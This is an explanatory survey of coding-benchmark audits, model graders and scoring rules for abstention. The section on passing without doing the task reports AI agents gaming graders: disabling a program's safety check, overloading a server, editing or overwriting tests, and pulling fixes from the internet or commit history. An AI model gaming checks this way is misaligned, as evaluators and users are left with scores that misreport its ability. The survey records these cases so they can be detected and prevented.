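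- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and must pass after the patch. Here, the developer added a check that kernS returns 2*x*/(*x* − 1) for the text in the report.
- Pass-to-pass tests, also called regression tests, passed before and must still pass. They catch a patch that repairs kernS but breaks something else. Half of all SWE-bench items have 51 or more.

The item counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes. The tests are the reference answer. The developer's fix, known as the gold patch, confirms that the item is solvable, but the grader doesn't compare the model's code with this patch.

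OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as a good item, and a reviewer gave its tests the best possible rating. But a patch with a special case for that exact text would pass the new check and leave the bug in place for similar formulas. The reviewers mainly asked whether the tests would reject valid fixes, not whether they would accept bad ones.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

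The original SWE-bench had many unfair items. In one, a user of the scikit-learn library asks why a setting has no effect. The test requires a warning in the exact words that its developers chose in a later discussion, which the model can't see. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 items, with three reviewers for each. It removed the 68.3% of items in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining items.

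In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's items were still faulty. They extrapolated from 40 items that none of the five leading systems had solved, 14 of which they judged invalid.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a larger audit that found more faults. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 items that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found material faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced details of one particular solution. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other faults.

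An item from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows the problem with tests that enforce implementation details. The issue is a request for type hints to appear in the diagrams that pylint draws. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the developer created for the fix, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails because the tests can't start.

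In a second SymPy item, the original pull request fixed three issues in one function, and the tests cover all three. The prompt describes only one of them. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 items, which o3 solved consistently. Their tests evidently accept some solutions, so overly strict tests are probably much rarer among them. If the reviewers were right about the 82 items, at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark is faulty, which is well above Brand and Denain's range. The audit is weak evidence of how many items have tests that accept wrong fixes, because such items look easy and would usually have stayed out of the sample.

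### Models that remember the fix

If the 82 faulty items were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. The leading score at the time was 80.9%, but it included passes on some of the faulty items. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 items that seemed almost impossible to solve from the description. The tests for one of them require a parameter named "edit_only", which the issue doesn't explicitly request. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the web framework Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

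OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about each item for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the description, the tests and the gold patch. One model judged how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in the strongest cases. GPT-5.2 reproduced one gold patch from a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of an item's description and fix from its identification number alone.

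These examples prove that the models had memorised some items, but they don't show how much this raised their scores. Remembering the gold patch is especially useful when the tests are too strict, because the patch contains the names and details that the issue leaves out. Near the ceiling, a higher score may therefore mean that a model remembers more of the fixes, not that it is better at programming. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

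### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Scale AI, tried to prevent both problems. It has 1,865 items: 731 public, 858 held back to test for overfitting, and 276 from private code bought from startups. The public items come from projects whose licences make companies less likely to train on their code. People wrote extra requirements for each item and, where necessary, listed the function and class names that the tests use. Such a list would have made the pylint item fair.

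The leading score on the 731 public items rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of those items. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates it to July 8, 2026.

An automated filter examined the prompts, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 items, which were then reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents ran the tests and explored the code, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 items broken (27.4% of the public set). In the second, five engineers assessed each item and formed a view before reading the automated analysis. They judged 249 items broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

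Neither review covered the 445 unflagged items, and both percentages count them as sound. The percentages are therefore minimum estimates, as long as the reviewers did not call sound items broken. The filter, however, screened every public item, including those that models usually solved, so this audit had a better chance of finding tests that were too lenient.

OpenAI had a reason to dislike SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on it in an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. But Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in June for a different reason. Some models were copying the fix from the project's commit history, the record of all changes to its code.

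A model can also pass a broken item. The leading model's score of 80.3% is about 587 items, but by the engineers' count only 482 are not broken, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 broken ones. It may have guessed, remembered or looked up a missing detail, or the tests may have been too easy.

### Which way each fault moves the score

OpenAI sorted the faults in SWE-Bench Pro into four groups, which also fit the examples from SWE-bench Verified:

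| Fault | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests need a function name that the issue never gives (pylint) | Lowers it |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt describes one issue and the tests cover three (SymPy) | Lowers it |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt asks for one space and the test requires two (OpenLibrary) | Lowers it |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests try only passwords that are text (Django) | Raises it |

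When a fault lowers scores, it does not affect all models equally. A model that has memorized the gold patch may still pass, while a model that follows the prompt fails.

Low-coverage tests were the most common complaint in 9.4% of the public items according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. The problem may be much more widespread. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified in two stages. A model first wrote tests for code that the fix affects but the existing tests never run. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches, found those that still passed, and added tests to reject them.

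Yu and colleagues ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from the top 30 systems on the leaderboard. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. *UTBoost* (2025) used extra tests and a better program for reading the test results, and found 169 wrong patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified.

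Stronger tests can be too strict. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 items by hand, found that their new tests for 53 of them required details of the gold patch, and corrected those tests. With those 53 items excluded, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%.

Their Django example is also debatable. The issue asks for a new way to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. Another 25 patches pass the original test but skip the conversion, so they fail if the password is a number. That is a real bug, but the issue as Yu and colleagues summarise it doesn't mention numeric passwords. A test for them could count as better coverage or as an unstated requirement.

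Harder items don't necessarily have better tests. On 150 items from SWE-Bench Pro, the same method lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

### Passing without doing the task

Agents sometimes pass the tests without even attempting the task. In *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) distinguish between solution contamination and grader gaming.

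In solution contamination, the agent finds the answer in its environment, for example online or in a file that the designers forgot to remove. This can happen even if the item is newer than the model's training data. CAISI found that o3 had downloaded a newer version of the software it was supposed to repair and read the fix there.

In grader gaming, the agent passes the automatic check in a way the designers did not intend. In one SWE-bench item, a bug caused a safety check inside the program to fail. OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the safety check and passed. In a computer security task, GPT-4o was supposed to use a specific flaw to make a server stop responding. It overloaded the server with data instead, and the grader detected only that the server had stopped.

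CAISI's *Background* counts these cases as cheating even if the prompt didn't forbid them. The model may have had no reason to think it was doing anything wrong, but the score still doesn't measure the intended skill. The cheating also puts models that stick to the intended method at a disadvantage.

CAISI searched its old transcripts for successful cheating and confirmed each case by hand. Models available in 2025 cheated successfully in at least 0.3% of task attempts on SWE-bench Verified and at least 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a test of hacking web software. Failed attempts to cheat were far more common. For example, several models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this didn't work because the harness restores the original tests before grading.

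Some benchmarks don't protect their tests from the agent being scored. In SWE-Lancer, which uses paid freelance programming jobs, the agent could overwrite the files that contained the tests. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% this way without completing any of the jobs.

### How designers close the shortcuts

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends the simplest defence against solution contamination, which is to delete the commit history and any leftover files that reveal the answer. CAISI now runs coding benchmarks without internet access. For security tasks, it lets models install software and visit approved websites, because human experts also consult documentation and a total ban would make the test less realistic.

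To prevent an agent from gaming the grader, designers can block its access to the grader's files or restore the original files before grading. They can also hide some tests that use different values from the visible ones, to catch code written only for the visible cases.

The prompt should state the rules the evaluator intends to enforce. CAISI's old prompt for CVE-Bench barred models from looking up more information about the flaw, but evaluators considered it reasonable to download the program's source code. The new prompt permits that and forbids looking up analyses of the flaw or ready-made attacks. It also warns that an agent will fail if it causes the required effect without exploiting the flaw. Evaluators need to enforce such rules, for example by searching the transcripts for violations. Otherwise, models that ignore the rules can outscore models that obey them.

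Zhu and colleagues turned precautions like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. One part covers whether an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability in question, and another covers whether the grader passes an attempt if and only if the task is complete. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had faults of the first type and seven had faults of the second. Zhu and colleagues also recommend writing an automatic solver that completes each task, to prove that the task is possible. Designers can pair it with an agent that does nothing. If the solver fails or the idle agent passes, the fault can't lie with the model under test.

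### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Even a sound test suite checks only how code behaves. A software project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable and follows its conventions. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The patches covered 95 issues and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

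The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they normally would, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each one. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection partly reflects the reviewer's taste. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

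Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests into the project. On average, the models scored 24 points lower when judged by maintainers than by the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. Some patches didn't solve the issue or broke other code, so better tests might have caught them. Others worked but were badly written.

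The comparison put the models at a disadvantage by giving them a single attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. It also favoured them, because the maintainers ignored the lack of new tests in the AI patches, although they would normally require them. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompts might fix many of the problems. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

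METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches for 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected an acceptable patch. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that many items that models often fail have unfair tests, but a patch that fails an unfair test can still be bad for other reasons, and 27 issues are too few to settle the question.

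Tests can't measure whether code is clear, and paying project maintainers to grade every benchmark run is too expensive. Measuring clarity at scale therefore requires using a model as one of the graders.

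## Scoring with another model as grader

A model grader receives a prompt with the item, the output and usually a reference answer or a rubric. It returns a verdict, often with a short reason, usually in a fixed format that the harness can read. The harness also needs a rule for verdicts it can't read. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, counts these as "not met", so the tested model loses points when the grader makes a formatting mistake.

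### Three uses of a model grader

How much to trust a model grader depends largely on how much knowledge the grading requires. The easiest task is checking whether an answer is equivalent to a reference, as in answer matching, because the grader doesn't need to solve the problem.

A grader scoring against a rubric decides whether the output meets each criterion. It needs only to read carefully to check a criterion such as "states that the delay was 150 minutes", but it must know the subject to check "gives accurate advice".

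In pairwise comparison, the grader compares two outputs and picks the better one. It often has no reference answer, so its choice depends on its own knowledge and preferences. The resulting win rate measures how often the grader picks one model's output over the other's, but not whether either output is good.

### Grading one answer by a rubric

Suppose a railway's chatbot is advising a customer whose train was 2.5 hours late. The railway gives a full refund for delays of more than 120 minutes if the customer claims within 28 days. The chatbot writes: "Your train was 150 minutes late, so you can claim a full refund. Fill in the form on our website and attach a copy of your passport." The railway doesn't ask for a passport.

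| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the customer can claim a full refund | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Gives the 28-day deadline | 3 | No | 0 |
| Explains how to claim | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Invents a condition for the refund | −4 | Yes | −4 |

The score is the points earned divided by the sum of the positive points, here 3/10, or 30%. A grader without the railway's rules in its prompt might rate the passport as plausible and skip the penalty, which would raise the score to 70%.

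### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses this method on 5,000 medical conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, some of the conversations are synthetic and others come from people who were trying to make models fail. Working with OpenAI, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote a rubric for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. Of the 48,562 criteria, about 39% concern completeness and 33% accuracy, and the rest cover context, communication and following instructions.

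The grader, GPT-4.1, checks one criterion at a time. The harness scores each conversation as in the railway example, then averages the scores.

To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians grade model responses against 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 grades. The physicians' grades were "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. OpenAI therefore used macro F1, which computes F1 separately for "met" and "not met" and averages the two. A grader that always answers "met" has a macro F1 of about 0.44, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.709.

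GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, which was 55–75% of the time. Physicians' low agreement limits how closely any grader can match them. The check also covered only the 34 shared criteria, and most of the benchmark's criteria apply to a single conversation.

The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strictly physicians graded explained 2.4% of the variation in grades. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Designers could prevent some of the disagreement by writing clearer items.

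Changing the grader changes the scores. Inspect Evals' public reimplementation of OpenAI's *HealthBench* uses GPT-4o mini as its grader. With this grader, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 22%, compared with 16% in OpenAI's paper, and o3 scored 50.5% on a sample of 250 conversations, compared with 60% in the paper. On a sample from the benchmark's hard subset, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5%, compared with 2% in the paper. A grader that more often gives credit wrongly and withholds it wrongly would raise low scores and lower high ones, although the samples and other settings may explain some of the difference.

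### Errors that a rubric does not cover

If the railway chatbot also gave a wrong telephone number, its score would stay at 30%, because no criterion mentions telephone numbers. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how often this happens with medical rubrics. They took answers from o3, used another model to insert one error into each, and graded both versions. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong doses and missed warnings. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the altered answers and judged in 80.3% of reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment.

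On HealthBench and two similar benchmarks, the original answer and the altered answer tied more often than either won. Farrow and colleagues counted a win for the original as 1 and a tie as ½, so a rubric that can't distinguish the two answers averages 0.5. HealthBench averaged 0.599, and HealthBench Professional, a newer version for clinicians, averaged close to 0.5. Wrong doses were among the errors that the rubrics caught least often, though the clinicians agreed that they mattered. The ties persisted with two other graders, so the main fault lies in the rubrics.

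More specific criteria help. In a separate test with pairs of correct and false answers, a general rubric worked much better with a strong grader than a weak one, but the gap narrowed when the rubric listed the facts to check. No rubric can list every error, though. Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim in an answer against search results. This caught over three quarters of the inserted errors in a sample of tied pairs, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those flags were right.

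### Omni-MATH-2

Omni-MATH is a set of 4,428 Olympiad-level mathematics problems. It has its own grader, Omni-Judge, an inexpensive open model trained to compare a final answer with the reference answer. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) cleaned the problems and tested the grader. A mathematician read every problem twice, edited 647, and tagged 247 as unsuitable for this kind of grading, for example because they asked for a proof or lacked a necessary image.

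Ballon and colleagues then gave the other 4,181 problems to five models and graded the answers with both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini:

| Model | Omni-Judge | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro ranked third with one grader and first with the other. Its two scores differed by 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems and by 12 points on the hardest.

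The graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these. Fourteen of the disagreements they examined came from flaws in the dataset, usually a wrong or incomplete reference answer. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest. It often failed to recognise equivalent answers, even ones as close as 1/2 + √93/6 and (3 + √93)/6.

If the sample is representative, Omni-Judge misgraded about 280 of GPT-5's 4,181 answers in this way, or nearly 7%; the 96.4% is not its overall error rate. GPT-5's two scores are still only one point apart because the errors went in both directions. Based on the totals, Omni-Judge rejected about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected.

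The study doesn't attribute every remaining failure to the dataset, the model or the grader. When both graders rejected an answer, the model may have been wrong, the reference answer may have been faulty, or both graders may have made the same mistake. Nobody checked those cases on the cleaned problems.

One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (*m*, *n*) for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference answer lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many, including (9, 2). GPT-5 found the complete family. As a grader, GPT-5 mini followed its instruction to trust the reference and marked GPT-5's answer wrong. Omni-Judge marked it correct, but only because it wrongly judged the two answers equivalent.

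The tagged problems also show how scores on a benchmark can stay below 100%. Of the 61 that had originally come with an image, GPT-5 correctly replied that 28 lacked the information needed to solve them. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. On another problem, which asks for an estimate, GPT-5's answer would have earned 18.44 points under the contest's rule but got no credit. A better model can't gain these points by answering correctly. Ballon and colleagues conclude that scores can level off because of the dataset and the grader while models are still improving.

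### Position, length and self-preference

Interest in model graders grew after Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, in 2023. Their graders agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Zheng and colleagues also found that graders could favour an answer because of its position, its length or the model that wrote it.

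Position bias matters most in pairwise comparison. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders on the same pairs of answers in both orders. An unbiased grader would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 points even though its verdicts were almost identical on repeated runs. Repeating a comparison in the same order therefore doesn't reveal this bias.

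The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and accept a winner only if the verdicts agree. But in *Judging the Judges* (2026), swapping the order made three graders 6.5 to 11.1 points less accurate on items designed to mislead them.

Length bias is harder to measure because a longer answer may be better. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), graders chose the longer summary in about 74% of the pairs they decided, but that figure doesn't separate bias from quality. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of graders, provides a better comparison because it includes pairs of responses that people rated as equal. When the grader chose a winner in those pairs, it chose the longer response 68.7% of the time.

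Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 graders. The result seems to depend on the grader and on what makes the answer longer. *Judging the Judges* found that Gemini and Llama graders preferred padded answers, while Claude slightly preferred shorter ones. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini always preferred an answer with an added authoritative-sounding but empty clause, yet it penalised obvious filler. Rubrics can also reward length, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length.

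Many graders also favour their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models answer medical questions and rank all the answers. Each ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by an average of 1.22 positions. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found self-preference in five of six graders. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5. Earlier work had found that it strongly favoured its own answers in programming but was biased against them in medicine.

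*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for its graders to favour their own model families. A designer can reduce the risk of this bias by choosing a grader from a family that is not being tested, or by combining graders from several families.

### Checking a grader against people

The only way to know how a grader performs on a particular benchmark is to have people grade a sample of the same outputs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a representative sample. People should grade it without first seeing the grader's verdicts.

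Raw agreement with people can be misleading. If 90% of the answers are right, a grader that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each gave its verdicts at random, in its usual proportions. For the grader that accepts everything, chance agreement is also 90%, so κ is 0, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

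On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues' 21 graders had raw agreement of 79–85% but a κ of only 0.38–0.51. κ corrects for chance agreement, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement would still give a κ of 0.70 if there were two equally common verdicts. The raw figures also leave out pairs that people called ties, while the kappas seem to include them.

A grader that does well on one kind of item may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench, where people had chosen the answer they preferred, but 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

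Kappa also doesn't show which kind of mistake a grader makes. To see that, evaluators need the grader's sensitivity, the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. A grader with high sensitivity and low specificity is too lenient.

### Correcting the score

These two numbers also make it possible to correct a score. Rearranging the earlier formula for measured accuracy gives the share of answers that are really right, *p*:

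*p* = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the grader accepts 50% of a model's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. Then the share of answers that are right, *p*, is 0.30/0.75, or 40%. Of every 100 answers, 40 are right and the grader accepts 38 of them. It also accepts 12 of the 60 wrong ones, for a total of 50.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders and shows how to account for the uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity. If people label 100 right and 100 wrong answers to estimate those rates, and the grader scores 1,000 outputs, the corrected score of 40% has a standard error of about 4 points. The uncorrected score of 50% has a standard error of only 1.6 points, but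 it is 10 points too high.

Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the specificity. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labels, people should label about twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

A model grader may not be worth using to estimate the score. If people graded 200 of the tested model's answers themselves, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, slightly lower than with the grader. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, and none was accurate enough to beat human grading alone, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark. If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85 for it to improve on human grading, even with unlimited outputs to grade. A grader is still useful when evaluators need a verdict on every item, for example to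 find failures.

### When the correction fails

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. As the denominator approaches 0, small errors in the estimated rates produce large errors in the corrected score.

The correction can also mislead when the grader's error rates differ between models. Suppose models A and B are both right 40% of the time, but B's wrong answers are more persuasive, so the grader's specificity is 0.80 on A and 0.70 on B. The grader accepts 50% of A's answers and 56% of B's. If the evaluator measures the error rates on A and uses them for both models, the corrected scores are 40% for A and 48% for B. The correction has widened B's lead from 6 points to 8, even though the models are equally accurate.

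*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. With Mistral Large as the grader, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. The grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The denominator was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

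Evaluators can detect this by labelling some answers from every model and comparing the grader's error rates across models. They can also estimate a separate correction for each model, but doing so requires more labels. In the biology case, separate corrections with the same formula gave a range too wide to be useful.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a few human grades with many model grades. People grade a random sample of the tested model's outputs, and the model grader grades all of them, including the sample. In the version called PPI++,

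estimate = human average on the sample + *λ* × (grader's average on all outputs − grader's average on the sample).

Suppose people accept 41% of a sample of 200 outputs, and the grader accepts 52% of the sample but 50% of all 1,000 outputs. The sample seems to contain slightly more good answers than the rest. The estimate is 41 + (50 − 52), or 39%, with *λ* = 1, and the human average of 41% with *λ* = 0. The method chooses *λ* to make the estimate as precise as possible, so it gives little weight to a poor grader. The calculation has no small denominator to amplify errors, and it also works for rubric scores.

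PPI++ performed best in Fiedler's tests but was not fully reliable. In the biology case with Mistral Large, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

The sample has to represent the outputs being scored. Lee and colleagues show that the basic method, with *λ* = 1, is biased if the sample has a different share of right answers from those outputs, for example because it came from an older model. The formula with sensitivity and specificity doesn't have this problem as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. For comparing models, it is usually safer to label a fresh random sample of each model's outputs and use PPI++.

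### Whether a weaker model can grade a stronger one

With a good reference answer, a model can often grade answers to problems it couldn't solve, as the small models did in the tests of answer matching. GPT-5 mini was a much better grader than Omni-Judge on Omni-MATH, although it is smaller and cheaper than GPT-5, whose answers it graded.

The grader still has to be able to tell whether the model's answer matches the reference. In one Omni-MATH problem, the reference is a sum and the model's answer is a short formula, ⌈*n*(*n* + 1)/3⌉. GPT-5 mini recognised that the two are equal, but Omni-Judge did not. A specific rubric helps a weak grader in the same way as a reference answer, because the experts who wrote the rubric supply the facts.

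The objection is much stronger when the grader has neither. In the answer-matching tests, graders were much less reliable without a reference. On JudgeBench, where graders must pick the correct one of two answers, Claude Opus 4.6 had a κ of 0.88 and GPT-4o only 0.31. A stronger model's wrong answers may also be harder to spot, which would lower the grader's specificity on the model the benchmark is meant to test.

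## Metrics for partial credit, abstention and confidence

After grading, benchmark designers still have to decide how much each kind of outcome counts. Accuracy gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, so a confident falsehood scores the same as "I don't know", and 19 correct steps out of 20 earn the same score as none. That may suit a benchmark's purpose, but it is a choice about which errors matter, and other metrics reflect different choices.

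### Precision and recall on a refusal test

Suppose a test of refusals has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. Precision is the share of its refusals that were of harmful requests. A model that refuses everything has a recall of 100%, so it looks perfectly safe if the designers count only the harmful requests. Its precision is 50%, because half of its refusals were of harmless requests.

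A better model refuses 95 of the 100 harmful requests and 5 of the 100 harmless ones, so its precision and recall are both 95%. But precision depends on the mix of requests. If only 100 of 10,000 real requests are harmful, the same model refuses 95 harmful requests and 495 harmless ones, and its precision falls to 16%. It is safer to report the percentages of harmful and harmless requests refused separately, since neither depends on the mix.

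Tests of abstention, where a model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge, need two rates. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) measures how often a model answers when it should abstain and how often it abstains needlessly. It counts needless abstentions only on questions the model has shown it can answer. If the supplied text is misleading, any answer counts as a failure, even a correct one, because the test is whether the model detects that the text is unreliable.

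A single number can also cover both errors. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) computes one F1 score for answering and another for abstaining, then takes their harmonic mean. A model that always or never abstains scores 0.

### When an answer is worth giving

A common scoring rule for abstention gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, where *t* is a threshold the designer chooses. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

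*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*).

The expected score from answering is above 0 when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. To maximise its expected score, a model should therefore answer only when its confidence is above *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model needs three correct answers to offset each error.

Suppose model A gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, while model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong and abstains on the other 40.

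| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | −40 |

A leads on accuracy, the two models tie at *t* = 0.25, and B leads at the other three thresholds. This is what would happen if A were the same as B except that it guessed on the 40 questions B skips. It would get 10 of them right and 30 wrong, a success rate of 25%, so guessing would raise its score only at thresholds below 0.25. At *t* = 0.9 both models would have done better to abstain on every question, because even B is right on only 83% of the questions it answers.

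### Whether scoring encourages hallucination

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that accuracy-based benchmarks are one reason models state plausible falsehoods. In the first stage of their argument, a model learns from a large body of text in which some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

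Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure. But developers optimise models for benchmarks, and under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining always scores 0, while a guess might score 1. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine use right-or-wrong grading. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point rubric, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair response with invented facts.

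They propose adding penalties to these established benchmarks, since a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh them. They also want the prompt to state the threshold. Without a stated threshold, a cautious model does best under a high penalty and a bold one under a low penalty. If the prompt gives the threshold, a single model can adjust to each one and do well on all of them. (Their text gives a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

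The argument establishes that guessing is the best strategy on most benchmarks, but neither the proof nor the count of benchmarks shows how much of models' actual guessing comes from this incentive.

Models' confidence predicts whether they are right, though imperfectly. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) therefore goes too far in objecting that new scoring rules can change how often a model abstains but can't give it a way to detect that it lacks knowledge. On that view, abstention is just another pattern learned from training data.

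### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, built a benchmark around such a penalty. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt tells the model that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. The main score is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions,

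which is the rule above with *t* = 0.5. A nearly correct answer, such as "25" when the reference is 24.8, earns 0, the same as an abstention.

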